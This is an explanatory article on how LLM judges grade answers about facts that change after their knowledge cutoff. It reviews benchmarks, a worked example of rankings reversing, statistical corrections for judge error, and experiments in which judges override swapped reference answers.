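# Limits of LLM-as-judge evaluation when the facts change over time

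## How an LLM judge works and where its facts come from

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other systems, usually other language models. Researchers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count how many words an output shares with a reference answer, do poorly on open-ended text. Developers also use judges to filter training data and to supply feedback while a new model trains. A judge's facts come from text that its developer collected before some date. After that date, people change jobs and regulators revise rules. A judge that checks a current answer against outdated facts can mark a true answer wrong or a false one right.

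### What goes in and what comes out

In their survey of the field, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, describe judging as a function. Into it go the item to evaluate, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference. Out of it come a result (a score, a label or a ranking), often an explanation, and sometimes advice on improving the item. The written criteria or score descriptions in the prompt are the rubric. A minimal prompt, in the style of the templates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), might read:

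```
Rate the answer below for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10.

Question:   Which company does the engineer work for now?
Answer:     She works at B.
Reference:  B          (optional line)

Give your reasoning first, then the score.
```

The running example is the engineer in this prompt, who worked at company A for some years and then moved to company B. She moved after the judge's knowledge cutoff, the approximate date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. Her employer is a time-varying fact, meaning its true value depends on the date asked about. The judge has to grade the answer "She works at B," which is true today. "She works at A" is an outdated answer, meaning it was true at an earlier date but is false at the date asked about.

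The prompt above is pointwise because the judge grades one output alone. A pairwise prompt shows two outputs and asks for the better one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write both as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the verdict, with n = 1 for pointwise grading and n = 2 for pairwise. Pointwise grading depends on score calibration, which is how well a judge's scores match human scores or a fixed level of quality. Pairwise grading is prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. The two formats can also disagree. A judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them side by side.

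For changing facts, the optional line matters more than either of these. When the line supplies a reference answer (the answer given as correct), the judging is reference-based, and the judge mainly compares two pieces of text. Without the line, the judging is reference-free, and the judge has to get the engineer's employer from its own weights. The *Guide* recommends references for factual tasks because the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

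A reference doesn't remove the problem of dates, because whoever compiles the answer key, the dataset's collected reference answers, has to keep it current. If the key still lists A, a judge that follows it will mark a true answer wrong. If the key lists B while the judge's weights favour A, what the model has stored contradicts what its prompt contains. This is called a knowledge conflict, and the setup doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow the prompt.

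Some judges receive documents instead. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) check statements about 10,000 Wikipedia subjects by giving a judge ten retrieved passages per statement and asking whether the passages support it, contradict it or leave it open. If the passages disagree, they instruct the judge to leave the statement open. Suppose an old staff page lists the engineer at A and a newer one lists her at B. A judge following that instruction would leave a statement about her employer open, even though a reader could settle it by checking the pages' dates.

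### A cutoff is a slope

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without documents or search. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, stresses that this differs from skill. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't derive the year a student contest began, so that fact must take up space in the weights. Estimates of total capacity are about two to four bits per parameter. Whether a model stores a fact depends heavily on how often the training text repeats it.

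Vendors usually publish a single cutoff date, which suggests that a model knows about everything before that date and nothing after it. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 35 models in *LLMLagBench*. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the event, and put them to each model. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for the points where the average drops.

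For xAI's Grok-4 the drop came in late 2024, close to the declared cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, dropped twice. Its average was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the measured drop was in September 2023, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. It declined only 32% of the questions past its measured boundary and answered most of the rest, even though the events were probably not in its training data.

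The grader in that experiment was DeepSeek-V3. On 500 questions it agreed well with two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 and 0.83. Yet the same benchmark places DeepSeek-V3's own last drop in July 2024, so it had only the reference to rely on when grading answers about 2025 events. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes make mistakes. Their example is a question about the date of the boxer George Foreman's death in March 2025, where a reply that he was still alive could earn a high score because it sounds reasonable. They consider such errors too rare to move the estimated boundaries, which seems right for their purpose but would be less reassuring to someone who cared about the score on that one question.

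Those models are now a year or more old, but current ones also lose accuracy gradually. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to fall with facts from October 2025 and reaches its lowest point eight months later, in June 2026, the cutoff month its vendor declares. GPT-5.6 Sol also reaches its lowest point in June 2026, but that is four months after its declared cutoff. Haiku 4.5's vendor gives two dates, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the whole of the training data. The timing also varies by subject. Haiku 5.5 reaches its lowest point in March 2026 on market movements and in August on macroeconomics and policy.

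A model's knowledge declines gradually as its cutoff approaches, and one reason is that people take time to write about anything new. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on programming libraries whose interfaces change between versions. On changing interfaces, scores fall by 4.8 points across releases that all predate the model's cutoff, and by a further 8.3 points beyond it, while scores on stable interfaces stay flat. *LibEvoBench* attributes this to the amount of code that had accumulated for each version by training time. *Dated Data* (2024) inspects open training sets and finds a second reason, which is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text, including near-duplicates of outdated pages that the filters miss. So even if the engineer had moved two months before the cutoff, the training data might hold six years of pages that place her at A and a single announcement that places her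 at B.

### When both values are in the weights

In that situation a model can store the new value and still give the old one. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this called evolveQA. They collected dated announcements from two cloud-computing providers and outbreak reports from the World Health Organization, picked out details that changed over time (how many regions offer a given service, for example), and wrote up to 922 questions about them. For each of 12 models, they set the correct answer as the latest value published before that model's cutoff, so in principle every model could have learned it.

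On open questions, accuracy ranged from 12% to 51%, and between 23% and 55% of the answers were outdated. When the same questions came with answer options, accuracy rose to between 53% and 76%. When a model had given an outdated answer to the open question, it picked the current option 32% of the time on the health reports, 41% on one cloud provider and 45% on the other. Some of those picks must have been lucky guesses, but the gap looks too large to be all luck.

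This matters for judging because a judge usually sees a candidate answer instead of having to produce one. Pairwise judging of "She works at A" against "She works at B" resembles the multiple-choice format, where models did fairly well. Pointwise judging is closer to a yes/no question. evolveQA includes yes/no questions in pairs, where one states the current value and the other a wrong one, and a model scores only if it accepts the first and rejects the second. The 12 models did so for roughly 33% to 68% of pairs, depending on model and subject. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, agreed with about 81% of true statements and about 63% of false ones in the unchanging control set, so as a judge it would pass B and quite often pass A as well.

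Nakshatri and colleagues graded the open answers with their own judge. The prompt included every dated answer, current and earlier, so the judge had little need to rely on facts learned in training. It classified each response as current, outdated or incorrect, and was right on about 96% of a 100-answer sample.

evolveQA's models date from 2025 or before. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found the same habit in much newer ones, using a single large event: on July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Of 67 models, at least 20 could name the new provinces when the question mentioned the reform. Yet when the question was a plain one about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question brought some of them up to 100%. (An old address does invite an answer from the old map, and for two of the strongest models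 that seems to be much of the explanation. Others kept giving the old province even when the question used a ward's current name.)

The preference for old values is far from universal. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office holder and counted only cases where a model could produce the newer name. In 4% to 10% of these, the model favoured the older name by default but switched when the question included a date. A model also has no single internal "now" that an evaluator could use to predict which facts are affected. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small models on 18 recurring facts and found that the same model was current on some and years behind on others.

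### Which facts, and about whom

How much a judge's age matters depends first on how quickly the fact changes. The usual division, from the question set FreshQA, is between facts that never change, facts that change slowly and facts that change fast. The engineer's birthplace never changes, so a judge of any age can grade it. Her employer's share price changes by the minute, so any stored value is almost certainly wrong, and this is usually clear from the question. Slow-changing facts, such as who she works for, are probably the riskiest. A stored value stays true for years, so a judge that relies on memory is usually right, and nothing in the question shows when that value has become outdated. If she stays in one job for a long time, the old value also appears many times in the training data. Hossain and colleagues suspect that this repetition makes old answers persist, though they tested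 the idea only indirectly.

The judge may also have nothing stored about the person in question. Most of the research above concerns heads of government, football coaches and large cloud providers, but most people whose jobs somebody might ask about are far less well known. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores the factuality of what models write about rivers, natural disasters and car models. GPT-5 scores from 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones, while a smaller Llama model's score falls by around half between popular and rare subjects. The probes in Li's study are closer to the running example because they ask about people, specifically a computer scientist's subfield and one real piece of work, such as a paper, a system or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't answer these reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations, and an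 engineer who has published nothing is likely to be harder still.

A model often answers a question even when it has stored no facts about the subject. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of one researcher's dissertation. Each gave a title, but none got the title or year right. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat invented concepts much like real but rare ones. A confident answer about an obscure person is therefore weak evidence that the person's name appeared in the model's training data.

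A judge can therefore fail on the engineer in two ways. It can hold an old belief, where "belief" is shorthand for the answer its weights favour, or it can hold no belief and guess. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, show both in the answers of one old model, Llama 2. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who once did. Asked the same about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that appears nowhere in the recorded list of the club's coaches. (The record could be incomplete, so a few such "inventions" may be real people.)

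The two errors look alike from the outside, and a model's confidence does not reliably reveal the first. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether standard measures of uncertainty and correctness could identify facts that had changed since the cutoff. Across six small models, these measures scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier reading the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93, so the activations contain some information about the change, but someone who sees only a judge's verdicts can't use it. This is a gap in confidence calibration, the match between how certain a judge appears and how often it is right. It also limits abstention, in which a judge declines to give a verdict, usually so that a person can decide. A judge that abstains only when unsure can still give a verdict based on a belief that was correct last year but no longer is.

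If the engineer is well known, the judge may strongly associate her with A and mark the answer "She works at B" wrong. If she is obscure, the judge scores that answer on how plausible it sounds, and would probably give "She works at A" a similar score.

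## What an out-of-date judge does to scores

Surveys of LLM judges usually illustrate the problem of outdated knowledge with a hypothetical example. Li and colleagues imagine a judge comparing two answers about COVID-19, one citing the World Health Organization's latest guidance and the other its guidance from 2020. If the newer guidance came out after the judge was trained, the judge might prefer the older answer. They suggest retraining the judge periodically or letting it query an up-to-date source, which treats the problem as mostly one of maintenance.

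*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that some verdicts need a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the judge's weights. Two of its examples are whether a stated dosage matches current prescribing information and whether a clinical recommendation fits updated guidelines. The survey calls this problem the "closed-world limit" and uses it to argue for judges that gather evidence before deciding.

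Better reasoning doesn't remove the limit. Suppose that in one world the engineer moved to company B after the judge's cutoff, and in another she stayed at company A. The judge's weights and prompt are the same in both worlds, so it accepts "She works at B" with the same probability, r. Its chance of error is 1 − r in the first world and r in the second, and these always add up to 1. A better model can lower the error in one world only by raising it equally in the other. A current reference answer in the prompt would let the judge tell the two worlds apart, provided it followed the reference. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that judges tend to favor their parametric knowledge when it conflicts with the reference.

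### Two errors from one belief

Consider a judge that grades from memory and acts on whatever employer its weights favour. There are four cases.

| | Judge's belief is current (B) | Judge's belief is outdated (A) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is current ("She works at B")** | Accepts a true answer | Rejects a true answer |
| **Answer is outdated ("She works at A")** | Rejects a false answer | Accepts a false answer |

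A judge with an outdated belief is therefore too strict with systems that have current information and too lenient with systems that share its old information. A pairwise judge makes both mistakes at once by choosing A over B. The judge rejects an answer that was never true, such as "She works at C," whether its belief is current or outdated, so someone who tests it only with plainly wrong answers won't notice the problem.

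Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the same mechanism on ordinary mistakes. They took 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and used one model's answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

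That experiment didn't test changing facts separately. But models trained around the same time learn from many of the same old pages, so an outdated value seems especially likely to be a shared mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a panel of strong judges may give less protection than it appears to.

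### How quickly beliefs go out of date

The simplest model gives every fact the same constant rate of change. If the rate is λ per year, the chance that a fact has changed at least once after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose λ = 0.25 per year and the judge's knowledge ends 18 months before the date asked about. The chance that a value has changed since then is 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31%, so a judge that had learned every value correctly at its cutoff would now be wrong about nearly a third of them. At this rate, an old value remains more likely than not to be true for about 2.8 years, so relying on it can be reasonable for any single item even when the judge is wrong about a large share of the whole set.

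If a judge's measured cutoff is earlier than its declared one, t should start at the measured cutoff. For GPT-OSS-120B, this would increase t from 18 to 28 months and raise the figure from 31% to 44%.

A rate of 0.25 is a reasonable starting point for employers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 22.2% of wage and salary workers in January 2024 had been with their employer for 12 months or less, and a constant rate of about 0.25 would produce that share. According to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026), the share had fallen to 20.6% by January 2026. That implies a rate of about 0.23 and lowers the 18-month figure to 29%.

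But the same statistics show that the rate isn't constant. At 0.25 a year, 39% of workers should have joined their employer within the past two years. The actual share in 2024 was 29.5%, lower than even the constant-rate figure for 18 months. Workers tend to be more likely to leave a new job than one they have held for a long time. The rate also varies a lot between age groups. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median time with an employer is 2.7 years for workers aged 25 to 34 and 9.6 years for those aged 55 to 64. If each group had its own constant rate, a judge 18 months out of date would have the wrong employer for 32% of the younger group and 10% of the older one.

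In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) found a similar pattern in other kinds of facts. Karhade measured how long values lasted in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records, and grouped the facts by how they behaved over time. In every Wikipedia group and nine of the ten patient groups (all but chemotherapy drugs), the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to be replaced soon. So an engineer who had been at A for ten years is less likely to have left than one who had just started.

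### How a ranking reverses

The next numbers are also illustrations. Suppose 30% of the items in a test have changed since the judge's cutoff, close to the 31% above, and the judge holds the old value for every one of them. It accepts an answer only if the answer matches its belief. Two systems take the test:

- Fresh is right on 90% of changed items and 90% of unchanged ones. When it is wrong, it never gives the old value.
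- Stale gives the old value on 95% of all items. On unchanged items the old value is still true. Its other answers are wrong in some other way.

| Share of all test items | Fresh, truly right | Fresh, accepted by judge | Stale, truly right | Stale, accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged items (70%) | 63% | 63% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Changed items (30%) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| **Total** | **90%** | **63%** | **66.5%** | **95%** |

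Fresh is ahead by 23.5 points, but the judge's scores put it 32 points behind. More test items wouldn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't average out.

The ranking can also reverse when a smaller share of items has changed. Let c be the share that has changed, a the accuracy of Fresh, and b the share of items on which Stale gives the old value. The true scores are a for Fresh and b(1 − c) for Stale, while the judge reports a(1 − c) and b. The ranking reverses whenever b lies between a(1 − c) and a/(1 − c). If only 5% of items have changed and both a and b are 90%, the true scores are 90% for Fresh and 85.5% for Stale, but the judge reports 85.5% for Fresh and 90% for Stale. A small share of changed items can therefore reverse the ranking only when the two systems score close together, as leading systems often do in published comparisons.

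### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have long had a method for working with an imperfect test. A screening test that misses some cases and raises some false alarms gives a biased estimate of how many people are ill, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Let θ be a system's true accuracy and p the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The accepted answers consist of right ones that the judge recognised and wrong ones that it let through:

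p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 66% of answers, the estimated true accuracy is 0.36/0.6, or 60%. In practice, the evaluator estimates the two rates from a sample of answers that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues tested this correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for one of two responses from anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined.

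Other researchers have since used this correction with newer judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments are similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the correction assumes these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a less successful case. A judge monitoring a deployed transaction system flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so the formula had no flags to rescale and couldn't recover any of the defects.

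The ranking reverses because the judge has different error rates on the two systems. On Fresh, its sensitivity is 63/90, or 0.70, and its specificity is 1. On Stale, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 5/33.5, or about 0.15. Its overall accuracy is almost the same on both, at 73% on Fresh and 71.5% on Stale, so an evaluator who checked only that figure would probably conclude that the judge treated both systems alike.

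Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows that the error in a reported difference between two groups equals the difference between their net errors. A group's net error is the share of all its answers that the judge wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects. Here the net errors are −27 points for Fresh and +28.5 for Stale, a difference of −55.5 points, which turns a true lead of 23.5 into a reported deficit of 32. Crayton's own experiment compared prompts, using questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. An automatic scorer did well overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, and it overstated one difference by 7 points relative to the main rater, another language model.

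Using one shared pair of error rates makes the result worse. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of labelled answers from the two systems, the sensitivity is 0.83 and the specificity is 0.34. The corrected accuracy is then −15% for Fresh and 171% for Stale. A different shared pair wouldn't restore the correct order of the systems either. When both systems have the same q₀ and q₁, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1. This divisor lies between 0 and 1 for any judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so the correction can enlarge the difference but can't reverse it.

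Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened those deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. This failure has the same form as one caused by outdated knowledge, though that probably wasn't the cause here.

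Kim and colleagues recommend estimating the judge's error rates separately for each system. In the example, this gives exactly 90% and 66.5%, but only because the rates are known exactly. When Fiedler used separate rates on the biology questions, one judge's 95% interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Crayton, with 48 labelled responses per prompt, also found the separately corrected difference too uncertain to use.

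Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of right answers changes after the labelling, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but changing facts alter those rates. In the constant-rate model, the judge's sensitivity on Fresh's answers is e^(−λt), which is 88% six months after the cutoff and 69% after 18 months. Someone who measured sensitivity at six months and reused the figure a year later would correct Fresh's score to 70%, when 90% of its answers are still right.

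An evaluator could also split the test by type of item instead of by system. Lee and colleagues suggest separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, and the same could be done for changed and unchanged facts. This works fairly well in the example, giving 93% for Fresh and 63.5% for Stale even when the systems share error rates. On changed items the judge accepts only wrong answers, so the formula in effect treats its approval as evidence against an answer. (The algebra allows this as long as q₀ + q₁ − 1 isn't zero, the condition stated in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).) Each group still needs enough labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected its scores separately for each product catalogue, and in one with only three labelled examples of a key type, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.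 The larger difficulty is that anyone who can tell which facts have changed has already done most of the work of writing a current answer key, and could grade against that instead.

### The missing number

The example assumes that the judge holds the old value for every changed item and always grades by it. If it does this for only a share s of the changed items and grades the rest correctly, its score for Fresh becomes 90 − 27s and its score for Stale becomes 66.5 + 28.5s. The two scores are equal when s is about 0.42, and the ranking reverses when s is higher. When s is lower, the ranking is correct but the judge can still understate Fresh's lead. At s = 0.2, for example, the measured lead is about 12 points instead of the true 23.5.

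The argument doesn't give a value of s for real judges. It could be low, because the judge may never have learned the old value or may take an unfamiliar answer as a sign that something has changed since its training. The second habit can also cause errors, since a judge that passes "She works at B" for that reason may also pass "She works at C." Still, s probably isn't negligible, given how often the models tested on evolveQA gave outdated answers to open questions. Answering differs from judging, so s has to be measured in experiments on judges, and it probably varies with the model, the kind of fact and the wording of the prompt.

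## Experiments in which the reference contradicts the judge's memory

Researchers can measure how often a judge grades by its own belief by giving it a reference that contradicts that belief and checking which of the two it follows. *Judging Against the Reference* describes a test of this kind on thirteen judges, in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had the judges grade answers against them. The task was to say whether an answer matched the reference, so a judge should have accepted a matching answer even when it believed the reference was wrong.

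### How the test works

The questions came from four existing datasets. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, PopQA's questions are mostly about people and creative works, and SciQ has science questions like those in school exams. The researchers used about 1,000 questions from each of these three and added 452 from FreshQA, the dataset whose questions are sorted by how quickly their answers change.

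The researchers replaced each reference in two ways. For a random swap, they used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, for example. For a plausible swap, they asked GPT-5 for a wrong answer that a person might give, such as Jens Lehmann, Germany's goalkeeper at the time. They kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen judges considered it wrong. GPT-4o then wrote one answer to match each original reference and another to match each replacement. Human annotators checked the swaps and GPT-4o's answers.

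Each question therefore has two references and two candidate answers, giving four combinations. The table shows them for the engineer example, assuming that A is both the original reference and the answer in the judge's memory, and that B is the replacement reference. The last two columns show two ways a judge can go wrong.

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict | Judge that ignores the reference | Judge that accepts only what fits both the reference and its belief |
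|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "She works at A" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A | "She works at B" | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| B | "She works at B" | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| B | "She works at A" | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The researchers computed accuracy separately for the two kinds of reference. With N questions, each kind of reference produces 2N verdicts:

accuracy with original references = right verdicts with original references / 2N

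accuracy with swapped references = right verdicts with swapped references / 2N

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

On this one question, both judges in the table score 2/2 with reference A. With reference B, the judge that ignores the reference scores 0/2, a gap of 100 points, and the judge that requires answers to match both the reference and its memory scores 1/2, a gap of 50. A judge that always follows the reference has no gap. A gap of around 50 points can therefore come from a judge that rejects every answer when given reference B, because half of those rejections are correct.

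### What the judges did

With the original references, every judge in the random-swap test was right at least 92% of the time on every dataset. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, for nine of the thirteen judges. "Reasoning" marks versions trained to work through a problem before answering.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
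|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
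| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o's gap on SciQ is close to 50 because it accepted only 14% of matching answers when both the reference and the answer had the swapped value. When the reference had the swapped value and the answer had the original one, it correctly rejected the answer 85.5% of the time. This pattern is much like the last column of the engineer table. On FreshQA with random swaps, GPT-4o accepted 34.6% of matching answers. When both the reference and the answer have the swapped value, the original answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so the judge must have been comparing the swapped value with something in its weights.

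Plausible swaps produced much smaller gaps, and on FreshQA only GPT-4o had a gap above 4.4 points. But the gap averages over matching and non-matching answers, so it understates how often some judges reject answers that match the reference. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, GPT-4o rejected 20% of matching answers, compared with 3% with the original references. GPT-4.1 rejected about 10%, and none of the other eleven judges rejected more than 3%.

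### Size and reasoning

The researchers conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. The evidence mostly supports this conclusion if capacity means the number of parameters. Among the Qwen-2.5 judges, the random-swap gap on NQ-Open was 23.7 points with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion. Qwen-3-30B did worse than Qwen-3-4B on all four datasets.

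But in the same results, some models have largely overcome this failure. GPT-5, released in August 2025, never had a gap above 2.8 points on any dataset or with either kind of swap. On NQ-Open, Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 28.9, while its reasoning version, which is the same size, had a gap of 7.2. Size also seems to help models that reason. The larger reasoning version had a gap of 13.8 on SciQ and the smaller one 40.0, although this compares only two models. The failure therefore looks more like a weakness of judges that answer without reasoning first than a fundamental limit of LLM judges. People still use many such judges because they are cheap.

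Reasoning also changed the kind of mistake the judge made. On SciQ with random swaps, the ordinary Qwen-3-4B accepted only 18% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. Its reasoning version accepted 93% of them, but it also accepted 76% of the original answers, which contradicted the reference. In the engineer's case, when the reference says B, the ordinary version would tend to reject "She works at B", while the reasoning version would accept it but often accept "She works at A" too. GPT-5 made few errors, but it also wrongly accepted answers more often than it wrongly rejected them. On NQ-Open, it rejected 1.3% of matching answers and accepted 7.4% of original answers.

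### Why judges ignore the reference

A judge might fail this test because it is bad at comparing a long answer with a short reference. To check this, the researchers collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared. The judges could evidently make the comparison when the swapped reference matched their own answers, which suggests that the failures come from conflict between the reference and the judge's memory.

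In the same result, the judges apparently accepted a correct reference over their own wrong answer, which the researchers don't discuss. This is encouraging, because a judge with outdated knowledge needs to do the same. On these questions the original reference contradicted the judge, so a judge that always put its belief first should have done worse with the original than with the swap, but accuracy was nearly the same with both. One likely reason is that a model's wrong answers are often guesses that are easy to override. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". A belief that web pages have repeated for years, such as that the engineer works at A, might be harder to displace.

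The researchers also tested the effect of fame. For questions about people, they used either one of the 50 most-viewed people in PopQA or one of the 50 least-viewed as the swapped reference. In one case, Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the star of *The Elephant Man*. For every judge, the gap was much larger with famous names. The researchers suggest that a judge has stronger associations with famous people, which make the contradiction more direct. It may also be easier for a judge to rule out Dwayne Johnson, because it has learned about his films, than someone it has learned little about. The experiment varied the fame of the new answer, which in the engineer's case would be the fame of company B, not how firmly the judge links her to A.

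Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, instead varied how well known the subject was, using 450 PopQA questions and five models that answered questions but didn't grade. When a false statement preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false statement, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second setup, all five models followed the false statement less often when the subject was better known, and each 2.7-fold increase in Wikipedia page views lowered the odds by 31% to 40%. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, describe the same tendency to keep high-confidence facts and defer to the prompt on unfamiliar ones.

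These rates of 98% and 99% are far higher than GPT-4o's 34.6%. The models differ, but the task may also matter. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false statement only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Asking a model to grade an answer as correct or incorrect may have partly the same effect, because it sounds like a request to check facts. If so, a judge could fail to follow a reference that the same model would repeat when answering a question.

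A judge's prior beliefs can affect its grades even when it has no reference. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, studied judges that rate how persuasive a text is. They found three kinds of failure, and in 88% of cases the judge's prior belief had inflated the rating. They found the same problem in judges grading essays and debates, where agreeing with the writer shouldn't count for much.

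### Changing the prompt

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to trust the reference. The researchers tested a prompt that did this, and three others, on GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in points for SciQ, where it was largest, and for FreshQA.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
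| Shown examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Told to reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Step by step, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade on the reference alone. This helped on every dataset but still left about two thirds of the random-swap gap on SciQ and FreshQA. The worked examples barely helped, and with plausible swaps they made the gap slightly larger on all four datasets.

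Step-by-step reasoning widened the SciQ gap from 48.7 to 66.2 with random swaps, but with plausible swaps it narrowed the gap on every dataset. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had given the right verdict under the standard prompt but the wrong one with step-by-step reasoning. In all 50, it had explicitly rejected the reference. In one case, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, that the answer repeated the error and that the correct answer was Shere Khan, and it marked the answer wrong.

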